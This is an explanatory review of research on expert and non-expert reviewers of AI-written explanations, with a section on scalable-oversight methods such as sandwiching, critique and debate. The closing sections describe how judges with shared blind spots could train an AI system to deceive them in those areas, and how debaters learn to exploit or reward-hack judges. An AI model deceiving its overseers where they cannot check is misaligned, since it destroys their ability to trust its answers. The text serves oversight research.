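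A majority vote of nine such non-experts would therefore catch only 27% of flaws, fewer than one of them would catch alone, but it would also flag only 5% of sound explanations. Its d′ would be 1.0, compared with 0.4 for a single non-expert, so the group would distinguish flawed work from sound work better but flag both less often. Requiring four flags out of nine instead of five would raise the hit rate to 52% and the false-alarm rate to 17%. An organization that uses many non-experts should compare such rates when choosing how many flags to require, because a majority is not necessarily the best threshold.

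### The Hong-Page theorem

People who favor mixed panels often cite a mathematical result that seems to go much further than the example. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, prove that under certain conditions a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individual performers. They summarized this as "diversity trumps ability".

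The theorem is about searching for the best of many possible solutions, such as the most efficient engine design. Its main premises are:

1. Wherever problem solvers start, they stop at a solution that is at least as good. They all agree on which solutions are better.
2. The problem is difficult, so no individual reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
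4. One individual performs better on average than everyone else.
5. A group stops only when none of its members can improve the current solution. For example, members might take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck.
6. Groups are random draws from the pool, the same individual can appear many times, and the groups can be as large as necessary.

The proof has two steps. First, a large enough random group will almost certainly contain every kind of problem solver in the pool. Since somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, this group reaches the best solution. Second, if we draw a far larger number of problem solvers and keep only the top performers, they will all be copies of the single best individual, because individuals can appear repeatedly. The copies get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than that one person, who sometimes fails by the second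 premise.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and tried them in sequence, looking for a higher value. A solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 would look one point ahead, then four, then eleven, and stop when none led to a higher value. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.5, and a group of the ten best individual solvers reached 92.6.

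The best individuals had nearly the same step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points, much as experts with similar training tend to miss the same errors. But the individuals in the simulation had nearly equal abilities. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. That gap is much smaller than the one between the expert who catches 80% of flaws and the non-expert who catches 40%.

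### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson published the best-known criticism, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, in 2014. She first gives a counterexample to the theorem as stated, with four solutions worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver can move from one of the solutions worth 2 to the other, which satisfies the formal version of the third premise but improves nothing. All the solvers together then do no better than the best one alone. Requiring that no two solutions be equally good repairs the theorem.

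Thompson's more serious objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. Suppose there are six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will probably produce a group that includes all six. The 50 best results from 10,000 rolls, however, will almost certainly be 50 copies of the same solver. Six different solvers unsurprisingly outperform one solver copied 50 times. An employer cannot hire 50 copies of one applicant, so Thompson argues that the theorem does not apply to hiring.

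Thompson also reproduced the simulation and formed groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median random group, so Thompson concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the result.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reply that Page had already added an assumption in 2007 that deals with the counterexample. They also reject randomness as the explanation. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so a solver with steps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one with steps of 9, 5 and 6. When Grim and colleagues chose groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, these groups clearly beat random ones. For a review panel, this would suggest choosing people who look for different flaws, not just people with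 different backgrounds.

But Grim and colleagues object that the values in the original simulation are completely random, so the best performers on one problem are merely lucky and do no better than others on the next. Real experts can use their skill on new problems. When Grim and colleagues gave neighboring points similar values, skill began to carry over between problems, and beyond a certain smoothness the best performers beat the random groups. Their lead was small (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting), and random groups regained the advantage when there were more step lengths to choose from. Reducing group size favored the best performers, while groups that mixed best performers with random members often did better than groups made up of only one or the other.

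*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) removes assumptions such as the use of clones from the theorem and presents a similar one in which ability beats diversity. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Hong and Page acknowledged that their model leaves out communication and learning.

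### Which premises a review panel meets

A review panel clearly meets the difficulty premise, since no reviewer catches every error. It may also meet the premise that there is a single best member. The other premises are doubtful or false for a panel.

The model assumes that nobody makes a solution worse, and this is the most important assumption that fails for review panels. Problem solvers in the model never raise false alarms, but a non-expert might persuade a panel to "correct" a true statement about tamoxifen. Reviewers also sometimes disagree about what would be an improvement, as the three psychiatrists did. A panel may have nobody who can see a particular flaw, and it has perhaps two to five members, none of whom is a clone of another.

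The theorem also cannot apply to a simple verdict of "flawed" or "sound". With only two options, one right and one wrong, an imperfect solver must stay at the wrong answer when it starts there, because solvers never leave the right one. If every solver does this, nobody can improve on the wrong answer, which contradicts the third premise.

*Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (Duijf, 2026) therefore uses a different model for yes-or-no decisions. Each simulated person consults five sources of evidence, some more reliable than others, and adopts the majority answer. Duijf compared nine-member teams of the most accurate individuals with nine-member teams whose members shared as few sources as possible.

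The diverse teams did better when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, and the expert teams did better when the sources were right 55% or 60% of the time. For teams that voted on their opinions, the accuracy gap between individuals explained this result. Diverse teams did better when the experts were less than about 8 percentage points more accurate than the diverse team's members, and worse when the gap was larger. Duijf concludes that expertise is more valuable when the problem is hard or the pool includes novices. In the review example, if flawed and sound items count equally, the expert is right 87.5% of the time and the non-expert 57.5%, a gap of 30 points.

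The experts in Duijf's model also tended to miss the same things. They relied on many of the same sources and disagreed with each other at most 25% of the time. A team of nine experts was never more than 1.7 points more accurate than its best member. The results hardly changed when teams shared their evidence instead of their opinions. But the model includes no mixed panels of experts and non-experts, and it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, whereas people who add a non-expert to a review usually care more about misses.

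The idea behind the theorem may be more useful for revising a text than for voting on it. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, concedes that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases, but defends what he calls "baton-passing", in which one person continues where another got stuck. An oncologist could correct the drug in the letter to the breast cancer patient, an accountant could correct the number of lymph nodes, and a patient could point out the confusing phrase. Each makes an improvement the others might not have thought of. This works as long as somebody can recognize a bad change and reverse it.

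### Tests of lay crowds

Fact-checking provides some of the best evidence on what groups of non-experts can do. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared lay and professional ratings of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated the articles' accuracy after reading only the headline and first sentence or so. The average ratings of small, politically balanced lay groups agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

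This is impressive for people who had read so little, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately, so their level of agreement was easier to match. The study also treated the fact-checkers' ratings as correct, so it could not show whether the lay groups caught false articles that the fact-checkers had passed. It supports using lay crowds as a cheaper substitute for fact-checkers more than adding lay people to a panel of fact-checkers.

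Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, had people evaluate 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication and got less encouraging results. Neither simple voting nor machine learning applied to the crowd's answers performed as well as professional fact-checkers. Crowds did best when they included only people who knew a lot about politics. Very recent stories may be harder for lay people because there is less to look up, and an AI answer to a new question would pose the same difficulty.

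In theory, if people make independent mistakes, averaging their suspicions increases d′ in proportion to the square root of the number of people. The expert's d′ in the example is about six times the non-expert's, so it would take about 35 non-experts to match the expert. In practice, lay people share misconceptions, such as taking "positive" to mean good news, and averaging does not remove an error that everybody makes.

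Recent studies of AI-written text, such as Chi and colleagues' comparison of lay and clinically trained raters, do not settle whether a mixed panel catches more errors, because they treat the expert labels as correct. By that standard, adding lay raters to an expert panel could only lower its score.

### Discussion and status

Discussion can alert the whole panel to an error that only one member noticed, or persuade that member to dismiss it. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people to assess an Austrian algorithm for predicting job seekers' chances of employment, using 36 short explanations. Twelve worked alone and the others in eight groups of three to five. The groups built a shared understanding and found arguments for and against using the system, but the individuals examined the explanations in more depth and did better on the study's tasks. The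 study was small and mostly qualitative, and its participants were not asked to find planted errors, but it gives some reason to have reviewers read alone before they talk.

Exchanging estimates can make a group's vote worse while making its average opinion better, according to *The Crowd Classification Problem*. Suppose five reviewers estimate how many errors a long AI-written report contains, and each votes to send it back if their estimate is above 10. The true number is 12. Three reviewers estimate 11, one 4 and one 3, so the average is 8 and the majority correctly votes to send the report back. After they compare estimates, the three who said 11 lower theirs to 9, and the other two raise theirs to 8. The average improves to 8.6, but nobody votes to send the report back.

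A panel can avoid this problem by recording each person's flags before the discussion and keeping them afterward. *The Crowd Classification Problem* goes further and recommends against voting when a group's goal is accuracy.

Discussion may be most useful when people can easily confirm a flaw once someone points it out. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate, even when members work separately. A larger panel may just produce more disagreement about whether an AI answer is too pushy with a suicidal person, which is harder to demonstrate than a miscounted lymph node.

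Even a provably correct answer may fail to persuade people if it comes from someone with low status. In a 1954 study, the psychologist Paul Torrance gave American bomber crews a puzzle about a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but many people get a different answer. Crews were more likely to adopt the right answer when the pilot had it than when the gunner did. The puzzle required only arithmetic, so flight training gave no reason to trust the pilots more.

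A non-expert on a panel of doctors may be right but fail to persuade the others, as gunners sometimes did in Torrance's study of military crews, or may not speak up at all. Letting panelists flag errors privately and in writing should help, and if objections are anonymous, experts can't dismiss them because of the person's status. However, the crews Torrance studied had a formal chain of command, and people reviewing AI output together may defer less.

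### Choosing the panel

The evidence supports some choices about a panel's members and procedures better than others. In the table, "Inferred" marks choices that follow from related evidence or the calculations above, but that the studies described here did not test on people reviewing AI explanations.

| Choice | Basis | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts read for external flaws | People with more knowledge rejected more wrong AI advice | Tested for single readers, inferred for panels |
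| Someone with good search habits checks names, references and sources | Fact-checkers judged an unfamiliar website better than historians did | Tested on websites, inferred for AI answers |
| One reader looks only for wrong sums, mismatched labels and contradictions | Scientists who searched trial reports for discrepancies found many | Tested for people with scientific training, inferred for non-experts |
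| Intended readers explain what the text means to them | People misread common medical phrases | Tested on medical phrases, inferred for AI answers |
| Reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's | Experiments that varied the order of human and AI answers | Tested, with mixed results |
| Reviewers record their flags before they talk | Exchanging estimates can make a vote less accurate | Tested for group votes, inferred for finding flaws |
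| An expert answers the non-expert's written reasons without knowing who wrote them | Crews adopted correct answers less often from members of lower status | Inferred |
| Intended readers see the text last | Experts' corrections may introduce new jargon | Inferred |

An oncologist and an accountant could read the letter to the breast cancer patient separately and at the same time. The oncologist would check the medical statements, and the accountant would check the numbers and look for contradictions. The accountant could cover the AI's total while adding up the lymph nodes, to avoid being influenced by it. The oncologist would then answer the accountant's objections and correct the letter.

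Several patients or other people without medical training would read the corrected version, because the corrections may be confusing too. An oncologist who replaces "HER2" with "the estrogen receptor" has made the sentence true, but not necessarily clearer to a patient. The readers should say in their own words whether the cancer has spread and what the drug does, as well as whether the letter is clear.

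Whether adding non-experts is justified depends on which errors the organization most needs to catch. If the main danger is a wrong drug, it should probably spend its money on a second oncologist, or on giving one oncologist more time. If patients often misunderstand letters that oncologists have approved, a second oncologist is unlikely to help much.

### Measuring a panel with planted flaws

An organization can find out which reviewers complement each other by planting flaws in real AI answers and mixing these with answers it has carefully checked. Each candidate reads every item alone, and the organization records who flagged what and why. It can then calculate from this record how any combination of these reviewers would have done if one person's flag were enough, or if a majority had to agree. Rules that involve discussion or written replies need a separate trial, because they depend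 on how people respond to each other.

The most useful figures are the share of the first expert's misses that each additional reviewer catches and the number of false alarms each one adds. If a second expert catches 80% of all flaws but only 20% of those the first expert missed, the two experts mostly miss the same flaws. Distinguishing a 20% catch rate from a 40% one at two standard errors takes about 40 misses. An expert who misses one flaw in five would need to review about 200 flawed explanations to produce that many.

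Whether a non-expert or a second expert appears to be the better addition can depend on the mix of planted flaws. Suppose the non-expert catches 80% of the internal flaws that the expert missed, but only 10% of the external ones. If half of the expert's misses in the test are internal, the non-expert catches 45% of all the misses, compared with the second expert's 20%. If only a tenth are internal, the non-expert catches 17%, and the second expert both catches more of the misses and raises fewer false alarms. The organization should report results separately for each kind of flaw, then weight them by how often experts miss that kind in ordinary use. It can estimate those frequencies by having a separate team examine a random sample of answers that the experts approved.

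## What experiments on overseeing stronger AI systems show about non-expert judges

An organization that checks letters to patients can choose an expert reviewer, such as an oncologist, or a non-expert, such as an accountant. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can judge AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. They are preparing for a time when AI systems know more than every specialist, which would make every human judge a non-expert. They therefore study non-expert judges, and some of their experiments show which errors these judges can catch.

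### Sandwiching

Researchers can't easily test an oversight method on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can score the results. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach called sandwiching to address this. Researchers choose a subject in which an AI system knows more than non-experts but less than experts. Non-experts answer questions with the AI system's help, and experts check the answers. If the non-experts' answers come close to the experts' own judgments, the method might also work once AI systems know more than experts.

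In sandwiching, as in other studies that use expert labels as the answer key, researchers assume that the experts are right. Suppose the experts get 10 of 100 questions wrong because of a gap in their shared training. A non-expert who answers all 100 correctly scores 90%, while one who gives the same answers as the experts, including the ten mistakes, scores 100%. Researchers who compare methods this way will prefer one that leads non-experts to repeat the experts' mistakes.

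Experts can also disagree with an answer key much more often than this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked clinicians to answer 319 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam collection. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. One clinician answered all of them and agreed with the official answer 52% of the time. Nine others divided the same questions among themselves and agreed with it 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer.

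These figures probably exaggerate how often clinicians are wrong. The researchers selected questions so that GPT-4's answer differed from the official one in 80% of cases, which makes faulty official answers more likely than usual. Most of the clinicians also worked in Britain, while the exam follows American practice. The researchers set the 97 questions aside as unreliable, which is sensible for a dataset but also removes the cases in which experts may all miss the same error.

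### Answering what you know and deferring otherwise

In an influential sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked people hard questions and let them chat with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and others were about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and the researchers thought this had helped.

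Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these conversations in *Confirmation Bias* and suggested a less encouraging explanation. They suspect that many people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. On the MMLU questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

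A person and a model can together outperform either one alone without anyone noticing an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses the model's answers instead of guessing, the pair scores 40% + 60% × 70%, or 82%. But if a newer model knows everything the person knows, the pair scores only what the model would score alone.

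This explanation fits the story questions, where people could not have known the answers beforehand and the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. But the reanalysis doesn't prove it, because harder questions could have led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers.

### 106 non-experts and an AI system that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would rarely know the answer. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers.

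For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and revised their estimates. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. The researchers had told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time.

A randomly chosen half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, one Lojban question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 had argued that one option used a word for crying and the other a word for screaming, so it suggested looking up both words. It also suggested checking the grammar, which is much harder for someone who doesn't know the language.

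Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Anyone who accepted all of the AI's answers would have scored 75%. In the first of two waves, participants with the guidance did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second, when participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, the groups did not differ significantly.

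Experts examined the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would probably lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as support for it. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs.

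For a single participant, becoming more confident can be reasonable. Suppose research exposes 40% of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing wrong should end up 83% sure. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 50%, because the people who found the error would drop to zero. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose, but less than confidence in the right answers, so the research had some value.

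The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes ten people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They were also right 73% of the time, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment.

People with similar average accuracy can catch very different numbers of errors. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer catches none of its 12 errors. Someone who is right 73% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's, would know the right answer to about 9 of those 12. The true number is probably lower, because questions that are hard for an AI system are often hard for people too. Still, this is a reason to have some reviewers work without seeing the AI's answer.

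Some participants reported medical or legal experience, or experience with invented languages, but such experience made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about expertise because the analysis combined all four subjects, which could have hidden an advantage that medical experience gave only on the surgery questions. Recchia and colleagues caution that confirmation bias might be weaker among expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate.

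### Why the baseline matters

The group without guidance took part in a version of open consultancy, in which the judge sees one AI system argue for the answer it has chosen. Many other experiments have used ordinary consultancy as their baseline, where researchers assign the AI system an answer to defend and that answer is wrong half the time.

In ordinary consultancy, a judge who always agrees with the AI system is right only 50% of the time, so an oversight method can beat this baseline fairly easily. Open consultancy is harder to beat because the AI system is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

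The baseline affects what an experiment shows about non-experts. A method can beat ordinary consultancy just by keeping judges from trusting an AI system that is wrong half the time. For a method to beat open consultancy, judges must reject some of the AI's errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

### Catching contradictions by asking questions

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each on the same subjects and let them discuss the questions with GPT-3.5, an even older model. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong. After the conversations, the participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 alone.

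Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) in which the AI's direct answer was wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they reached a wrong answer in about 18% of the cases in which its direct answer was right. If these count as hits and false alarms, d′ is about 0.6, so participants could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but not well.

Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them, the AI had supported the right answer after all. In 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. This is some of the best evidence that non-experts can catch an AI system's errors in a subject they don't know.

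The approach depends on the AI system being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues expect it to fail against a system that has consistent but false beliefs, or one that deceives people competently. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself often enough for ordinary people to notice, but newer models may not.

Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate than the other participants when the AI was wrong.

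### How critique and debate work

In critique, one AI system answers a question, and then the same system or another one lists problems with the answer. The judge reads both before giving a verdict. *FindTheFlaws* describes an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read AI-written critiques. But critics sometimes invent problems, so critiques can also cause false alarms.

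Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive the same question, and each defends a different answer.
2. Each makes an opening argument.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who is right.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward.

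Debate relies on the assumption that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If so, AI systems trained by debating should learn that they are more likely to win by being honest.

Both methods can turn an external flaw into an internal one. The letter to the breast cancer patient claimed that tamoxifen blocks HER2, and an accountant reading it would have no reason to doubt this. A critic might reply that, according to the drug's prescribing information, tamoxifen acts on the estrogen receptor. The accountant would then have two statements that can't both be right and would know to check the prescribing information.

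The judge needs something to check, such as a source, a calculation or a short step of reasoning, to tell which statement is true, and some questions offer nothing like that. *FindTheFlaws* gives the example of guessing the next word in a complex document. An AI system may identify the most likely word without being able to explain all the patterns behind its guess, and a less likely word may be easier to defend. Judging whether a mole looks suspicious could pose the same problem.

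A debater may also defend a false claim with an argument that has so many steps that an honest opponent can't show the judge where it goes wrong. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A non-expert judge may then have to weigh a long, orderly argument against a vague objection.

### Debates with hidden information

The first experiments with human judges had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a story that the judges could not see, and judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit for both human and AI judges. In their experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate.

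The judges in these experiments were non-experts only because they hadn't read the story. A debater could expose a false claim by quoting a passage from the story, which the judge could understand without special training.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage as well as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used AI models as judges, found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

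Elasky and colleagues also used AI judges, on programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. One AI system proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of AI models compared with open consultancy, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

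If people behave similarly, a critic that knows less than an oncologist but more than an accountant would help only the accountant, and only if the accountant looked up the critic's claims. Five pairings of AI models are weak evidence about people, but researchers could test this prediction by giving experts and non-experts the same critiques.

### Debates about unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to a hidden text. The researchers recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

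Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that heard from a single AI consultant assigned a side, accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The improvement after debates was statistically significant, but the judges were still not very accurate. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers from 92 people after the debates, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. They had also started 10 points below the consultancy group, which left them more room to improve. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

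*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after debates than after consultancy. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, less often than AI models told to adopt human personas.

### Persuasive wording in debates

A debate can also mislead judges if one side is better at sounding convincing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit common biases, while keeping the facts of the case the same. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

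The rewriting shifted verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the rhetoric in an ordinary debate would probably be less effective. An AI system trained to win debates might use more effective rhetoric.

People who correctly identified the altered side were less likely to choose it (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit, as one would expect when the altered side is right half the time. People who notice that an argument is manipulative have a reason to discount its style, but they still don't know whether its conclusion is false.

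Nine of the 242 people who explained their verdicts said they had relied mainly on an inconsistency in a story or testimony, and all nine were right. This is weak evidence that looking for contradictions helps, because all nine had read the easiest of the four stories, in which most people found the culprit anyway.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the speaking order was fixed within each story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. With only four stories, the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking order from that of difficulty.

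Judges' confidence did not reliably predict whether they were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61% of judges were right after a debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, fewer than half of the most confident judges found the culprit. An organization that wants to give more weight to confident reviewers should first check whether their confidence predicts their accuracy on the task at hand.

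Experience with debating or detective stories did not help Liu and colleagues' judges either. Judges who said they were very familiar with detective stories found the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those less familiar. The difference may well be due to chance, because it was one of many comparisons and only just reached statistical significance. Familiarity with detective fiction is also very different from training in a subject such as medicine, where an expert may know that a persuasive claim is false.

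### What each kind of judge might get wrong

None of the debate experiments above compared domain experts with non-experts as judges of the same AI arguments, but they do help identify what could go wrong with each kind of judge.

| Possible problem | Who seems more at risk | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to the AI | Non-experts | Recchia and colleagues found that non-experts became more confident in wrong answers after research |
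| Being swayed by persuasive wording | Non-experts | Liu and colleagues found a shift of 8.6 points, but did not test subject knowledge |
| Sticking to a wrong first belief | Experts | Carro and colleagues found that less confident people gained slightly more from debates, but the difference was not significant and all were non-experts |
| Filling in a missing step | Experts | None of these experiments tested it |

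A strong first belief usually helps an expert because it is usually right. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of an answer before each debate and is right 90% of the time, while a non-expert starts at 50%. Each debate provides evidence that favors one side by three to one, and favors the right side 75% of the time.

The non-expert follows the debate and is right 75% of the time. The expert starts out favoring an answer by nine to one, so three-to-one evidence against it from a debate is never enough to change the expert's mind. The expert is therefore right 90% of the time, but the debates never correct the expert's mistakes. If the debates are equally informative on the questions the expert gets wrong, the non-expert gets 75% of those questions right.

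In this invented example, the two judges disagree on 30 of 100 questions. The expert is right in 75% of those disagreements and the non-expert in 25%. Replacing the expert with the non-expert would therefore be a mistake, but their disagreement could justify a second look if errors would be serious. Persuasive falsehoods would make the non-expert's verdict less useful.

Experts can also defer to AI. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* could read GPT-4's explanations, most of which defended an answer that differed from the official one. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that the model did badly on this set. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' rates of agreement hardly changed.

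The researchers gave the warning partway through instead of randomizing it, so something else may have changed at the same time. But at least one trained clinician seems to have trusted the AI too much until told how often it was wrong.

### A dataset that could support a direct test

*FindTheFlaws* contains much of the material that a comparison of expert and non-expert judges would need. Its five collections cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban. They include both sound and flawed explanations, and most of the flawed ones come with expert notes that describe or locate the error. The researchers also had other experts or annotators attempt some of the tasks:

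| What the experts checked | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ calculated from these rates | Identified the error in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to hard medical questions | 44% | 8% | 1.3 | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 9% | 2.6 | 85% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 4% | 2.7 | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 1% | 3.4 | 87% |
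| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 7% | 2.9 | 60% |

The last column shows why a test should ask people whether an explanation is flawed and, if so, what the flaw is. Experts flagged 92% of the flawed arguments about programs but identified the recorded error in only 60%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since an AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

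Experts did especially badly when an argument's conclusion about whether a program was faulty was correct but its reasoning was bad. They identified the recorded problem in only 26% of these arguments. Non-experts might have the same difficulty.

The researchers did not give these tasks to non-experts. Doing so would let them directly compare the two groups' hits, false alarms and correctly identified errors. For the sentences about law, surgery and Lojban, the experts looked for statements that made no logical sense, seemed untrue, or seemed true but misleading. These categories roughly match internal, external and communication flaws, so researchers could use the experts' comments to sort the errors and compare the groups on each kind.

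The sentences on which experts disagreed may be the most interesting. At least one expert flagged 2,786 sentences, and only one expert flagged 890 of these. *FindTheFlaws* labels those 890 ambiguous and leaves them out of its scores. Some are probably false alarms, but others may be real flaws that one expert noticed and another missed. If non-experts flagged some of them for plausible reasons, another group of experts could check whether those reasons were correct.

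Some of the collections are less fair to non-experts than others. For 191 graduate-level science questions, experts designed the flawed solutions to be subtle enough to fool non-experts, even those who could search online. Non-experts would probably do badly on these, but that would be weak evidence of how they handle ordinary AI errors. The programs are a better starting point because researchers can check whether they work by running them, without relying on either group's opinion. But reading a program takes some training, so the non-experts would have to be people who can follow code but don't specialize in programming.

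The flaws also come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, or from people who edited those models' work. A test today should add errors from current models, which may contradict themselves less often.

### What systematic errors would do to a safety argument

A judge's pattern of errors matters more when the verdicts are used to train an AI system. Suppose one judge chooses the right side in 60% of debates on every kind of question. Honest debaters then win more often than dishonest ones, so training still favors honesty. Another judge is right on 95% of questions but always wrong on the other 5%, all of which concern drug interactions. This judge is far more accurate overall, but training on its verdicts teaches the AI system to defend false claims about drug interactions.

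Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketch a safety case based on debate, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Elasky and colleagues explain that this safety case depends on debate providing a reward signal that people can trust, along with further assumptions about training and obfuscated arguments. Systematic human errors would undermine the reward signal. Judges who share a blind spot could reward deception there, so an AI system could learn to deceive them in that area while staying honest where they are reliable.

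Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and suggest that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

AI systems learn to exploit judges in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training with AI judges. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in their tests, but a critic with so few words may not be able to explain a subtle error. This would be a particular problem for non-experts, who need more explanation than experts but may also be easier to mislead with a long one.

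In their experiments, Carro and colleagues had groups of non-experts vote, giving more weight to confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after debates. This shows that voting can raise accuracy, but the debaters had not been trained to exploit the voters.

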